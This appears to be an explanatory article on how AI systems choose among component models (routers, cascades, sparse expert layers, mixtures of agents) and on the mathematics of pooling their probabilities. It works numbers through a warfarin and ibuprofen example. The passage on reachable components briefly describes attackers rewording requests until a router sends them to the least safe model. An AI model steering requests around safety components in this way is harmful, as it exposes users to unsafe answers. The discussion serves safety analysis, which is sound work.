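# Routing, mixture-of-experts and mixture-of-agents: systems that choose among component models for each input

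## How a system chooses among models for each input

Many AI products that look like a single model contain several. A chatbot may keep a small, cheap language model and a large, slow one behind the same text box, with software choosing which one gets each question. A single language model may itself consist of hundreds of sub-networks, only a few of which run for any given word. Other systems send the same question to half a dozen models at once and have another model write the answer from their drafts. These designs go by many names (routing, cascading, mixture of experts, mixture of agents, ensembling), and their inventors were mostly solving different problems. In all of them, the system determines for each input which of its parts influence the output.

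A component model is any one of the distinct models or sub-networks that the larger system can call on. The gate is the rule that looks at an input and gives each component a weight for it. Write x for the input and suppose there are n components. The gate turns x into n weights, w₁(x) to wₙ(x), none of them negative, which sum to one. A combination rule then turns the weighted components into one answer. The simplest rule multiplies each component's output by its weight and adds up the results:

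f(x) = w₁(x)·E₁(x) + w₂(x)·E₂(x) + … + wₙ(x)·Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is what component i produces for x. This is how *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines a mixture of experts, and the idea goes back at least to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991. Other combination rules average or multiply the components' probabilities, or pass one component's output through untouched.

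Most importantly, each weight w(x) depends on the input x. In *Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Model Averaging for Conditional Generative Models*, Gong, He and Zhang (2026) combined a pool of separate generative models in two ways. Their static version uses one set of weights for every input, while their adaptive version uses a small neural network to compute new weights for each input. Fixed weights can't adjust for a model that may be excellent on one kind of input and poor on another, so the adaptive version would be expected to do better. It generally beat the alternatives in their tests on tabular, image and text data.

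Most gates compute their weights from scores. Suppose three components score 2, 1 and 0 on some input. A softmax gate raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A gate that keeps only the two highest scores gives weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0. A gate that keeps only the highest gives 1, 0 and 0. Giving one component all the weight is hard selection. Blending is any combination in which two or more components affect the answer to the same input, however unequal their weights.

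Dropping components makes a system sensitive to small changes in its input. For example, two components might score 1.01 and 1.00 on one phrasing of a question, and 1.00 and 1.01 on a slightly different phrasing. The softmax weights over all the components barely change, but under hard selection the answer comes from a different model.

### One request, four designs

Suppose a user asks, "My father takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his knee?" Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a careless yes could harm the father.

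In a model with sparse expert layers, the software first cuts the question into tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a long list of numbers. At a sparse expert layer, a gate scores the layer's experts (sub-networks that the developers train together with the gate), runs the few that score highest for that token, and adds up their outputs by weight. Each expert that runs adjusts the token's numbers rather than answering the question about the father. In V4-Pro, a large recent model from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek (2026), each expert layer has 384 experts to choose from, plus one that always runs, and six of the 384 run for each token. About 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3 percent, are active for any one token. "Warfarin" and "knee" may well go to different experts, and either may go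 to a different six at the next layer. In the first three expert layers, a fixed formula maps each token's ID number to its experts, so "knee" gets the same ones whatever the context.

A router reads the whole question and picks one complete model to answer it before any model starts writing. *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the job into steps. The router turns the question into a numerical representation, does the same for each candidate model, scores each pairing of question and model, and applies a decision rule, usually "take the highest score". The score can weigh quality against price. Suppose the cheap model has a predicted quality of 0.80 and costs 1 cent, while the expensive one has a predicted quality of 0.90 and costs 10 cents. If the operator subtracts 0.02 for each cent spent, the cheap model wins by 0.78 to 0.70. If the penalty is only 0.005, the expensive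 one wins by 0.85 to 0.795. To train a router to predict quality, developers typically run every candidate on a large set of benchmark questions and record how each one did. OpenAI describes a router of this general type in GPT-5 that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. The warfarin question is short and plainly worded, so a router that goes by apparent difficulty could easily send it to the cheap model, and the user would get that model's answer.

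In a cascade, a small model drafts an answer and a test estimates whether the draft is good enough. If the draft fails, the question goes to a bigger model. Passing an input to another model or to a person is called deferral. In *FrugalGPT*, a system covered in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), the developers fix the order of the models in advance, and a small language model scores each question together with its draft. If the score clears the threshold for that step, the draft goes to the user. *AutoMix*, another system in the survey, has the small model grade its own draft. If the small model answers the warfarin question with a fluent, confident "yes, that's fine" and the scorer rates it highly, the user gets that answer and the bigger model never runs.

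A mixture of agents runs all of its models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design. Several language models, called proposers, each draft an answer, and another model, the aggregator, reads the drafts and writes the final answer. Models in optional layers between them read the previous layer's drafts and write new ones. A shorthand such as 3-3-1 gives the number of models in each layer. The paper's default system had two layers of six models followed by a single aggregator, for a total of thirteen model runs per question. The aggregator's instructions include a warning that some drafts may be biased or wrong.

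The weights are harder to find in the last design, a mixture of agents. Wang and colleagues compare it to the formula for expert layers and say that a language model does the work of both the gate and the experts. If five drafts warn about bleeding and one says ibuprofen is fine, the aggregator may leave out the dissenting advice, mention it, or adopt it, and there is no list of weights to inspect. The common form is still a way to think about a mixture of agents, since some drafts influence the answer more than others, but it doesn't describe a calculation that the system performs.

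| Design | What the gate selects | How often | What the gate takes in | How many components shape the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert layer | Sub-networks | Every token, at every expert layer | The token's current internal state, or in some layers only its ID | One or a few per token and layer; many over a whole answer |
| Router | A whole model | Every request, or every turn of a conversation | The request, sometimes with user history and model prices | One |
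| Cascade | A whole model | Every request, again after each draft | The request, the latest draft and often a confidence score | Usually one; more if a later model edits an earlier draft |
| Mixture of agents | No explicit selection: all proposers run | Every request, once per layer | The request and all the drafts from the layer before | The aggregator and potentially every proposer |

Real systems don't always fit a single row. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether the choice comes before, during or after the models write, and its middle category includes systems that switch between two complete models token by token, even in mid-sentence. In some translation cascades, the second model revises the first one's draft, so both contribute to the text. Designs can also be nested. A router can make a hard selection of one whole model,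 such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which then blends six experts for every token, so whether the system "selects" or "blends" depends on the level being described.

### What the choice is for

Systems usually choose among components to save computation. Running thirteen models for every question takes a lot of computation, and so does running all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token. A gate that chooses components before they run saves the computation that the others would have used. A mixture of agents loses this saving and uses extra computation to try to produce a better answer.

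Another reason is that models are good at different things. Feng and colleagues compared routers with fixed choices over a pool of 18 models, and the learned routers did 14.6 percent better, in relative terms, than the best single model. Always picking the largest model cost the most and gave only middling results, because smaller models were right on many questions that the largest one got wrong. These figures come from the developers' own benchmark, and no router was best across all tasks and budgets.

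Developers also use the gate between models, or a blend of their outputs, as a safety device. Chen and colleagues describe a classifier that chooses, at each token, between a model without safety training, used for its factual knowledge, and one with safety training, used for its ability to follow instructions and avoid harm. Another method averages a large model's token probabilities with those of a small, benign model to reduce problems such as copied text and the effects of poisoned training data.

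These methods differ from merging, in which engineers combine the parameters of several models into one network. Merging can give a different result from blending the models' outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by the square of its single parameter, and two copies of it have parameters 1 and 3. For an input of 1, the copies output 1 and 9, which average to 5. Averaging the parameters first gives one model with parameter 2, which outputs 4. The more important difference is that merging leaves only one network, which uses the same parameters for the warfarin question and a request for a poem, with no gate to give either original model more weight.

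DeepSeek's report uses "experts" for both the components inside its model's layers and the separate specialist models the company trained for fields such as mathematics and coding. The company then trained a single student model to imitate all the specialists. The student writes text, and training pushes its word probabilities towards those of the specialists. The specialists are used only during training. When someone uses the finished model, it chooses among the experts inside its layers, making a new choice for each token.

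### Two claims about power and safety

One measure of such a system's safety is the harm rate, the share of a stated set of requests on which a model or system gives a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to 4 of 200 ordinary medical questions, its harm rate on that set is 2 percent. The same model might give harmful answers to 60 of 200 requests written specifically to get around its safety training, a harm rate of 30 percent. A harm rate therefore means little unless the set of requests is specified. It also gives every harmful answer equal weight, whether the answer is bad advice about a sore knee or instructions for a weapon. The measure is useful because it applies to both a single component and the whole system, so the two can be compared.

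A system can also do well on the requests its developers tried but badly in use because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs it was tuned on and those it receives. For example, a router tuned on tidy English exam questions may receive the warfarin question in dictated, half-Polish sentences. The component models may handle such input worse, and the gate may also misjudge which of them handles it best. Moslem and Kelleher found that few routing methods had been explicitly tested for distribution shift, and they call this a real gap. Even if the requests stay the same, a gate can become outdated when a provider updates one of the models and the gate keeps scoring it on its old record.

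With these terms in hand, it is possible to state two claims that people find natural on first meeting such systems.

One claim is that a system of this kind is an input-dependent dictatorship, in which each input has one dictator, who may differ from input to input. In social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' views into decisions, a dictator is a member whose view the group adopts whatever the others think. The claim is plausible because under hard selection the system's output is the chosen component's output. For the same reason, *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) treats the chosen model's performance as an inherent limit on routing.

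The other claim is that a system is only as safe as the least safe component a request can reach. A component is reachable if a user can send a request that causes it to answer. A model that sits on a server but that no request triggers doesn't count. A fallback, the model that answers when the first choice is blocked, unavailable or over its usage limit, counts if users can trigger it. OpenAI's description of GPT-5, for example, includes smaller models that take over once a user hits the limit. The claim is plausible because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the gate sends it to the weakest model. With some routers, rewording may not even be necessary. Moslem and Kelleher describe a benchmark on which routers sent attempts to break safety rules to weaker, less safe models.

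## Averaging, multiplying or picking one: the mathematics of combining models

Statisticians studied how to combine several experts' probabilities for decades before anyone combined language models. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give the examples of a panel of climate experts who must give a government a single report and a jury that must settle the facts of a case despite disagreeing. The same formulas work for component models, because a language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token and, by multiplying token probabilities, to each possible answer.

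Write Pᵢ(y|x) for the probability that component i gives to outcome y on input x, and keep wᵢ(x) for the gate's weight. The linear pool is a weighted average:

L(y|x) = w₁(x)·P₁(y|x) + … + wₙ(x)·Pₙ(y|x)

The logarithmic pool raises each probability to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales:

G(y|x) = P₁(y|x)^w₁(x) × … × Pₙ(y|x)^wₙ(x) ÷ Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of those products over all outcomes, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The name comes from averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Most language models end by turning raw scores (logits) into probabilities with a softmax, and averaging two models' logits before the softmax gives exactly this pool. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the choice between the pools as a choice between averaging probabilities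 and averaging logits.

Top-one gating needs no arithmetic on the outputs:

H(y|x) = Pₖ(y|x), where k is the component with the highest gate score on x

Suppose each possible answer to a question is good, vague or harmful. Model 1 gives these categories probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and Model 2 gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60. With equal weights, the linear pool averages 0.01 and 0.60 to give the harmful category 0.305. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two models' probabilities for each category and takes the square root, which gives 0.458 for good, 0.170 for vague and 0.077 for harmful. Dividing by their sum, 0.706, gives the harmful category a final probability of 0.110.

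| Rule | Weights on models 1 and 2 | Good | Vague | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.195 | 0.305 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| Linear pool | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.660 | 0.271 | 0.069 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.284 | 0.016 |
| Top-one gating | Model 1 scores higher | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 |
| Top-one gating | Model 2 scores higher | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

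A linear pool can't give the harmful answer a probability below model 2's weight times 0.60. With a weight of 0.1, that floor is 0.06, which is most of the 0.069 in the table. The logarithmic pool has no such floor, and its result is very close to model 1's own figure.

All of this assumes that the gate favours the right model. If it instead puts 0.9 on model 2, the harmful answer gets a probability of 0.541 under the linear pool, 0.476 under the logarithmic pool and 0.60 under top-one gating. Multiplying helps a little, but not enough to rely on.

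### How averaging turns into picking

Top-one gating looks like a different kind of rule from the linear pool, but a single dial connects them. A softmax gate can divide its scores by a number T, the temperature, before it computes the weights:

wᵢ(x) = e^(sᵢ(x)/T) ÷ (e^(s₁(x)/T) + … + e^(sₙ(x)/T))

(T is the gate's temperature, which is separate from the temperature that controls how randomly a language model chooses words.) The ratio of any other component's weight to the leading component's weight is e^(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference between their scores. As T falls towards zero with the gap held fixed, gap/T grows without limit and the ratio goes to zero. Since the weights sum to one, the leader's weight goes to one.

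In the example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 mean that model 1's score is about 2.2 higher than model 2's, the natural logarithm of 9. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9 to 1 up to 81 to 1, and lowers the harmful answer's probability in the linear pool from 0.069 to 0.017. At a temperature of 0.25, the odds are 6,561 to 1 and the probability is 0.0101, almost the same as model 1's own 0.01. Raising the temperature moves the weights towards equality and the harmful answer's probability towards 0.305. In general, the pool's probability for any outcome differs from that of the highest-weighted model by at most the total weight on the other models.

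Two components with exactly equal scores keep equal weights at every temperature, so a top-one gate needs a separate rule for breaking ties. Near-ties cause more trouble in practice. If one component scores 1.01 and another 1.00, a temperature of 0.01 still gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the temperature has to drop to about 0.001 before the higher-scoring one gets nearly all the weight. So no single low temperature makes a softmax gate behave like a top-one gate on every input.

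The logarithmic pool also tends to the leader's distribution, as long as no component gives any outcome a probability of zero. Zero raised to any positive weight is zero, so even a component with a weight of one in a million can rule out an outcome.

### Two ways of being close

Each pool is the best possible compromise as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, written KL(P‖Q), in one of its two directions. The divergence is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over all outcomes y, weighted by their probabilities under P. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, which is why the two directions give different pools.

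The linear and logarithmic pools each give the single distribution Q that is closest on average to all the components Pᵢ, but under different measures of closeness. The linear pool minimises the weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Pᵢ‖Q), while the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average of KL(Q‖Pᵢ). *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham et al., 2022), a survey of pooling rules, sets out both results.

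The linear pool L minimizes the average of KL(Pᵢ‖Q) because that average equals a constant plus KL(L‖Q), which is zero only when Q equals L. The logarithmic pool G minimizes the average of KL(Q‖Pᵢ) because that average equals KL(Q‖G) minus ln Z, where Z is G's normalizing constant and doesn't depend on Q. Some other papers use "forward" for the divergence that Koliander and colleagues call "reverse".

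The two directions of KL divergence penalize different mistakes. KL(Pᵢ‖Q) is large when Q gives little probability to an outcome that a component considers likely. Model 2 assigns the harmful answer a probability of 0.60, so that outcome adds 0.41 to model 2's divergence from the linear pool and 1.02 to its divergence from the logarithmic pool. KL(Q‖Pᵢ) is large when Q gives a lot of probability to an outcome that a component considers nearly impossible. Model 1 assigns the harmful answer only 0.01, so that outcome adds 1.04 under the linear pool and 0.26 under the logarithmic pool. Averaging therefore preserves outcomes that any component considers likely, even when multiplying would suppress them because another component nearly rules them out.

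### What each rule preserves

Razafindralambo and colleagues compare the linear pool to a logical "or" and the product to a logical "and". The two differ most when one model gives an answer zero probability. If model 1 moved its 0.01 from the harmful answer to the vague one, then with equal weights the linear pool would still give the harmful answer 0.30, but the logarithmic pool would give it zero. This veto happens because one zero makes the whole product zero.

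A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model in a logarithmic pool can sharply reduce an answer's probability but can't veto it outright. If model 1 assigns the harmful answer a probability of 0.0001, the logarithmic pool assigns it 0.012 and the linear pool 0.30. A broken or malicious component can suppress the correct answer just as effectively, which is presumably why Razafindralambo and colleagues call the product pessimistic and "even dictatorial". They also repeat an observation, made at least as early as Genest and Zidek's 1986 review, that products tend to concentrate on a single region where the components agree, whereas averages often keep several peaks.

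A less obvious advantage of the linear pool is that merging some outcomes, which statisticians call marginalisation, does not change the probability it gives to the others. Suppose the operator stops distinguishing vague answers from harmful ones and records only whether an answer is good. Model 1 now gives good 0.70 and not good 0.30, and model 2 gives 0.30 and 0.70. A linear pool with equal weights gives good 0.50, the same as before the merger. The logarithmic pool also gives 0.50 if the operator merges first, but it gave 0.649 with three outcomes. Its probability of a good answer therefore depends on how finely the operator divides the bad ones. This is a problem for anyone using such a pool to estimate safety, because the categories in a safety evaluation are usually chosen for convenience.

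Averaging is essentially the only way to avoid this. With at least three outcomes, if a pooling rule keeps any unanimous opinion unchanged and gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, it must be a linear pool, meaning a weighted average.

The advantage reverses when new evidence arrives. The example's numbers can also be read as two models' probabilities for a draft that already exists. Suppose an automatic filter then raises an alarm that is twice as likely for a harmful draft as for a good or vague one. Under Bayes' rule, each model's probability for harmful is doubled and all its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Model 1's probability for harmful rises from 0.01 to about 0.02, and model 2's from 0.60 to 0.75. Averaging these updated probabilities gives 0.385, while averaging first and then updating gives 0.467. The logarithmic pool gives 0.198 in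 either order. A pool for which the order makes no difference is called externally Bayesian.

The linear pool's mismatch arises because the alarm is evidence about the models as well as the draft. Model 2 had given the alarm a higher probability than model 1 had. A system that also multiplied each model's weight by the probability that model had given the alarm would shift the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to 0.39 and 0.61, and it would get 0.467 in both orders. The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian when its weights are fixed, but it can lose this property when evidence reaches a language model as extra text in the prompt, as it often does. The extra text changes x, and a gate that reads the new x may assign different weights.

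Koliander and colleagues find that only one rule agrees with both merging and updating. It copies one fixed member's distribution and ignores the rest. They call it dictatorship pooling, and it satisfies ten of their twelve axioms, which they take as a sign that a rule can satisfy many axioms without being useful. Top-one gating is this rule for any single input, but not quite across inputs. The gate may switch models when the new evidence arrives, and then choosing and updating no longer agree.

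Unanimity is the mildest of these requirements. If every component has the same distribution, both pools return it, because the weights sum to one. Geoffrey Hinton's products of experts (2002) fail this test because they multiply the distributions without weights and then rescale. Combining two copies of model 1 this way gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.01, because the product treats the second copy as independent evidence. Koliander and colleagues show that for such a multiplication to be right, the members must have made independent observations and the rule must correct for the starting opinion they shared. Two language models trained on much the same web pages are far from independent.

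A logarithmic pool can give a harmful answer a higher probability than any of its components does. Suppose two models each give the harmful answer a probability of 0.10. One gives 0.89 to a good answer and 0.01 to a vague one, and the other reverses those two figures. A linear pool keeps the harmful answer at 0.10, but a logarithmic pool with equal weights raises it to 0.35. The models' disagreement about the harmless answers shrinks both of their weighted products to 0.094, while the harmful answer's stays at 0.10, and rescaling the three to sum to 1 more than triples the harmful answer's probability. Under a linear pool, the probability of harm always lies between the lowest and highest component's figures. Multiplying is therefore the cautious option, as is usually assumed, only when the components disagree about the harm itself.

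### Whether the members gain from pooling

Stone (1961), in *The Opinion Pool*, studied decisions made by averaging experts' probabilities and then choosing the action that is best under that average. He proved that the group does no worse than its worst member under certain conditions, some on the probabilities and others on the available actions and their payoffs. Without such conditions, the group can do worse than its worst member.

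Suppose a patient has infection A, B or C. One doctor is certain it's A and would prescribe a drug that cures A and C. Another is certain it's B and would prescribe a drug that cures B and C. A third drug cures A or B 60 percent of the time and does nothing for C. Averaging the doctors' opinions gives A and B a 50 percent chance each, so the third drug looks best, with a 60 percent chance of a cure against 50 percent for either of the others. But if the patient has C, either doctor's drug would cure him and the third drug won't. Choosing an action after averaging the experts' opinions can therefore lead to one that neither expert would have chosen.

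Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when joining a pool leaves every member better off. They study a single network that can be described as a coalition of smaller agents, but the mathematics also covers separate models. Each member is a probability distribution that gives every outcome in a finite set a nonzero probability. A member's welfare from an outcome is its log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. A member gains from the pool if its average log score is higher when outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution.

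They prove that no linear pool can make one member better off without making another worse off. Their proof uses the fact that averaging distributions increases entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A shorter proof uses Gibbs' inequality, the fact that a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. If outcomes come from P, every other distribution has a lower average log score than P.

Let Sⱼ be member j's average log score on outcomes from its own distribution. The linear pool draws each outcome from member j's distribution with probability wⱼ, so member i's welfare under the pool is the weighted average, over all j, of the score that i's distribution gets on outcomes from j's. By Gibbs' inequality, each of those scores is at most Sⱼ, so member i's welfare under the pool is at most w₁S₁ + … + wₙSₙ. This bound is the same for every member and can't exceed the highest Sⱼ. The member with the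 highest own score therefore can't gain from pooling, and it loses if the members' distributions differ at all, because Gibbs' inequality is then strict for at least one j. If the distributions are identical, pooling changes nothing for any member.

The most certain member is bound to lose, since a higher own score means a more concentrated distribution. In the example, model 1's own score is −0.65 and model 2's is −0.90, so the ceiling with equal weights is −0.78. Under the linear pool, model 1 gets −1.82 and model 2 gets −1.21. Both lose, but model 1 loses far more because it assigned almost no probability to outcomes that occur 30 percent of the time under the pool.

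A logarithmic pool can do better if there are at least three outcomes. Lee and colleagues build cases in which every member is nearly sure of a shared favourite and has its own second choice, to which the others give almost no probability. For example, suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.899, 0.100 and 0.001, and a second member gives them 0.899, 0.001 and 0.100. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives about 0.978 to the favourite and 0.011 to each of the others. Both members' average scores rise from −0.33 to −0.20. The linear pool gives each second choice about 0.05, and both members' scores fall to −0.56.

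With only two outcomes, two members that disagree can't both gain from pooling. The pool's probability for the first outcome falls strictly between theirs. A member gains only if the pool gives a higher probability than the member does to the outcome that member thinks more likely. If both members favour the same outcome, the pool is less extreme than one of them, and that member loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

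Having three outcomes makes a shared gain possible but doesn't guarantee it. Models 1 and 2 both lose under the logarithmic pool with equal weights, at −1.04 and −1.39 respectively, and they still both lose with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of members are incompatible, meaning that every choice of positive weights leaves at least one member worse off. The possibility of a shared gain still favours logarithmic pools over linear ones.

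Log score is a questionable measure of welfare because it can count a member as better off without its own uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is perfectly justified. Lee and colleagues defend it on the grounds that training pushes a network to maximise the log-probability of its training text. This is true, but in training the text is fixed and the network changes, whereas their definition of welfare fixes the member's distribution and varies the outcomes. Model 1 would therefore score highest if the system always gave the good answer, at −0.36 against the −0.65 it gets from its own distribution. The unanimous gain in the case with three outcomes is of the same kind, since both members end up with a more decisive version of an opinion they already shared. A member that gives every outcome the same probability has the same score whatever happens, so it can't gain or lose.

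Using log score to measure a model's welfare also treats its predictions as preferences. If a model puts 0.60 on the harmful answer, its measured welfare rises when the system gives more harmful answers, and an operator has no reason to promote this kind of welfare.

The impossibility for linear pools depends on this choice of measure, as another construction in the same paper shows. In it, Lee and colleagues allow any measure of welfare and describe members that are each nearly sure of one outcome but value a different one. A logarithmic pool with equal weights gives every outcome the same probability, and every member gains. Because the construction is symmetric, a linear pool with equal weights gives the same distribution, so every member gains from that too. The members are contrived, since they mostly predict outcomes they don't value, but they show that the theorem is about linear pools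 under log scores and doesn't prove that averaging always makes some member worse off.

A pool can also be scored by the log of the probability it gave to the outcome that actually occurs. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, either pool's log score is at least the average of its members' log scores, whatever the outcome. If the example's outcome is good, the members average −0.78, the linear pool scores −0.69 and the logarithmic pool −0.43. If the outcome is harmful, the members average −2.56, the linear pool scores −1.19 and the logarithmic pool −2.21. The logarithmic pool's gain over the members' average is 0.35 in both cases, because it always equals −ln Z. The linear pool's gain is small when the members gave the actual outcome similar probabilities and large when one gave it a much higher probability than the other.

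The same paper places the two pools at the ends of a range of averages, set by a number r that is 0 for the logarithmic pool and 1 for the linear one. The guarantee holds for every r from 0 to 1. For any other r, it fails for some combinations of members and outcomes. These failures occur where the members disagree strongly if r is below 0, and where they agree if r is above 1. The guarantee only compares a pool with its average member, so a pool may not beat its best member. An operator who knew which member was best would usually just use that one.

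### Drawing one model instead of averaging

A system can sample from a linear pool without computing an average. It draws one model at random, using the gate's weights as probabilities, and returns only that model's answer. To get the probability of outcome y, multiply the chance of drawing each model by the chance that it produces y, then add the results across all models, which is the same calculation as the linear pool's formula.

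In 1,000 runs of the example with equal weights, model 2 answers about 500 times, and about 300 of those answers are harmful. Model 1 adds about 5 harmful answers, for a total of about 305. Lee and colleagues call drawing one model at random to answer a random dictatorship, a term that also appears in Allan Gibbard's theorem about voting by lottery. Someone who sees a single answer can't tell whether the operator averaged the distributions or drew a model. The logarithmic pool has no equivalent lottery over its members, because the product involves all of their probabilities at once.

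The equivalence holds only for a single random answer. It fails, for example, if the system always gives the most probable answer. With equal weights, the linear pool's most probable answer is the good one, with probability 0.50, so the system never gives a harmful answer. If the system instead draws a model first and gives that model's most probable answer, half of its answers are harmful.

If a user sends the question twice and the system draws a new model each time, the probability of at least one harmful answer is 0.52. If the system draws a model once and keeps it for the whole conversation, the probability falls to 0.43 because the risk is concentrated on fewer users. Half of them get model 1 throughout and almost never see a harmful answer, while the other half have a 0.84 probability of seeing at least one.

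Because language models write one token at a time, an operator can pool their probabilities for whole answers or for each token. With a linear pool, these are different systems. Pooling whole answers multiplies each model's token probabilities across the entire text and then averages the results, while pooling by token averages the probabilities at each step and then multiplies the averages. The safety method from the previous section that averages a large model's token probabilities with those of a small, benign model pools by token.

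Suppose two models answer the earlier warfarin question, and one always writes "Avoid ibuprofen" while the other always writes "Take paracetamol". Pooling whole answers gives one or the other, and neither recommends the dangerous drug. If the system instead averages the models' probabilities at each word with equal weights, and each model keeps to its own second word whatever the first word was, it writes "Take ibuprofen" a quarter of the time. Its harm rate on this question is therefore 25 percent, although each model's is zero.

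Real language models read the text so far, and a good one would often avoid finishing "Take" with "ibuprofen". Even so, each model has to continue sentences that it would never have started, and how well it writes its own sentences doesn't reliably predict how well it does this. The problem is that the weights stay fixed, even though the word "Take" makes it clear which model the sentence came from. If the system multiplied each model's weight by the probability that the model had given to every word so far, and then rescaled the weights, the first model's weight would drop to zero and "paracetamol" would follow. With that correction, pooling by token reproduces the pool of whole answers exactly.

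Logarithmic pools have a version of the same problem. Suppose two models agree that an answer should start with A or B, at even odds. After A they disagree about the next word, one giving two options 0.9 and 0.1 and the other giving them 0.1 and 0.9. After B they agree completely. A logarithmic pool that works token by token starts with A half the time, because it rescales at each step and cannot account for the later disagreement. A logarithmic pool of whole answers starts with A only 37.5 percent of the time, because the disagreement lowers the pooled score of every answer that begins with A. Computing that pool exactly requires the rescaling total Z over every possible answer, which is infeasible for all but very short texts. Operators who multiply models' probabilities therefore do it token by token and accept the difference.

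## Sparse expert layers: selection inside one network

The experts in the earliest mixtures were complete small networks, each able to give an answer by itself. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues aimed to reduce the interference that occurs when one network learns several tasks, since adjusting it for one task can undo what it learned for another. They trained several networks together with a gate that set the weight of each network's output for each training case. Whether the experts divided the cases among themselves depended on the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

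Earlier systems had used the error of the blended answer. If d is the correct output, oᵢ is expert i's output and pᵢ is its gate weight, that loss is

E = (d − (p₁o₁ + … + pₙoₙ))²

If the correct output is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 6 and 12, their blend is 9. That is too low, so training raises both outputs, even though 12 is already too high. Each expert learns to cancel the error the others leave, so a change in one changes what all the others should output. Experts trained this way cooperate, and the system tends to need many of them for every case.

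Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the gate's weights as the chances of picking each expert, and used the average error of the expert picked:

E = p₁(d − o₁)² + … + pₙ(d − oₙ)²

This loss compares each expert directly with the correct output, so the output of 6 moves up and the output of 12 moves down. The squared errors are 16 and 4, with a weighted average of 10. Training gives more weight to any expert whose error is below the average, so the second expert gains weight on cases like this one. With more weight, it learns more from such cases and gets better at them. The experts now compete, and the system tends to end up using a single expert for each case.

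They ran their reported experiments with a third loss, which worked better:

E = −log(p₁e^(−(d − o₁)²/2) + … + pₙe^(−(d − oₙ)²/2))

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log score of a linear pool in which each expert contributes a bell curve centred on its output. Under the second loss, each expert's adjustment is proportional to its weight times its error, so with equal weights the expert that is wrong by 4 moves twice as fast as the one that is wrong by 2. The third loss instead weights the experts by how well they did, giving 0.0025 to the first and 0.9975 to the second, so nearly all the learning goes to the expert that was already closer.

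The task was to distinguish four vowels using two measurements of the sound, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts and ordinary networks of similar size all got 90 percent of the test cases right, but the mixtures needed about half as many passes through the data (1,124 and 1,083 on average, against 2,209 and 2,435). Different experts specialized in different pairs of easily confused vowels. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with practically zero weight. This did no harm in a small vowel problem, but it became a serious difficulty once experts were large and needed a lot of computation.

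### One token through a modern layer

A modern sparse expert layer keeps the gate but no longer requires each expert to produce an answer. Each token arrives as a vector x, a list of numbers that the earlier layers have built up. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, describe the standard calculation. The gate has one row of learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies that row by x, number by number, and adds up the results (often with a constant) to get the expert's score sᵢ. The layer runs only the set S of the k experts with the highest scores, turns those scores into weights gᵢ with a softmax, and adds the weighted outputs to the vector that came in:

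new x = x + (the sum of gᵢ·Eᵢ(x) over the experts i in S)

Suppose the token's vector is (0.5, 1.0), and the layer has four experts and runs the two with the highest scores. If the gate's row for expert A is (0.8, 1.0), A scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 1.4. If B, C and D score 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, the layer runs A and B, and a softmax over their two scores gives them weights of 0.69 and 0.31. If A outputs (2, −1) and B outputs (−1, 3), the weighted sum is (1.07, 0.24). The layer adds this to the token's original vector and passes (1.57, 1.24) to the next layer. C and D don't run, and their scores don't affect the result as long as they stay below B's.

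In Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 layers has eight experts and runs two of them per token. The layers add their outputs to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

Training a sparse expert model reduces the error of its final prediction, which depends on the combined output of the experts that ran. Each of those experts therefore learns to supply what the others leave out, which is the problem Jacobs and colleagues criticised. Top-k selection limits this to a few experts at a time, but the model still isn't trained with their 1991 loss, which trained each expert to produce the whole answer.

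### Keeping every expert in use

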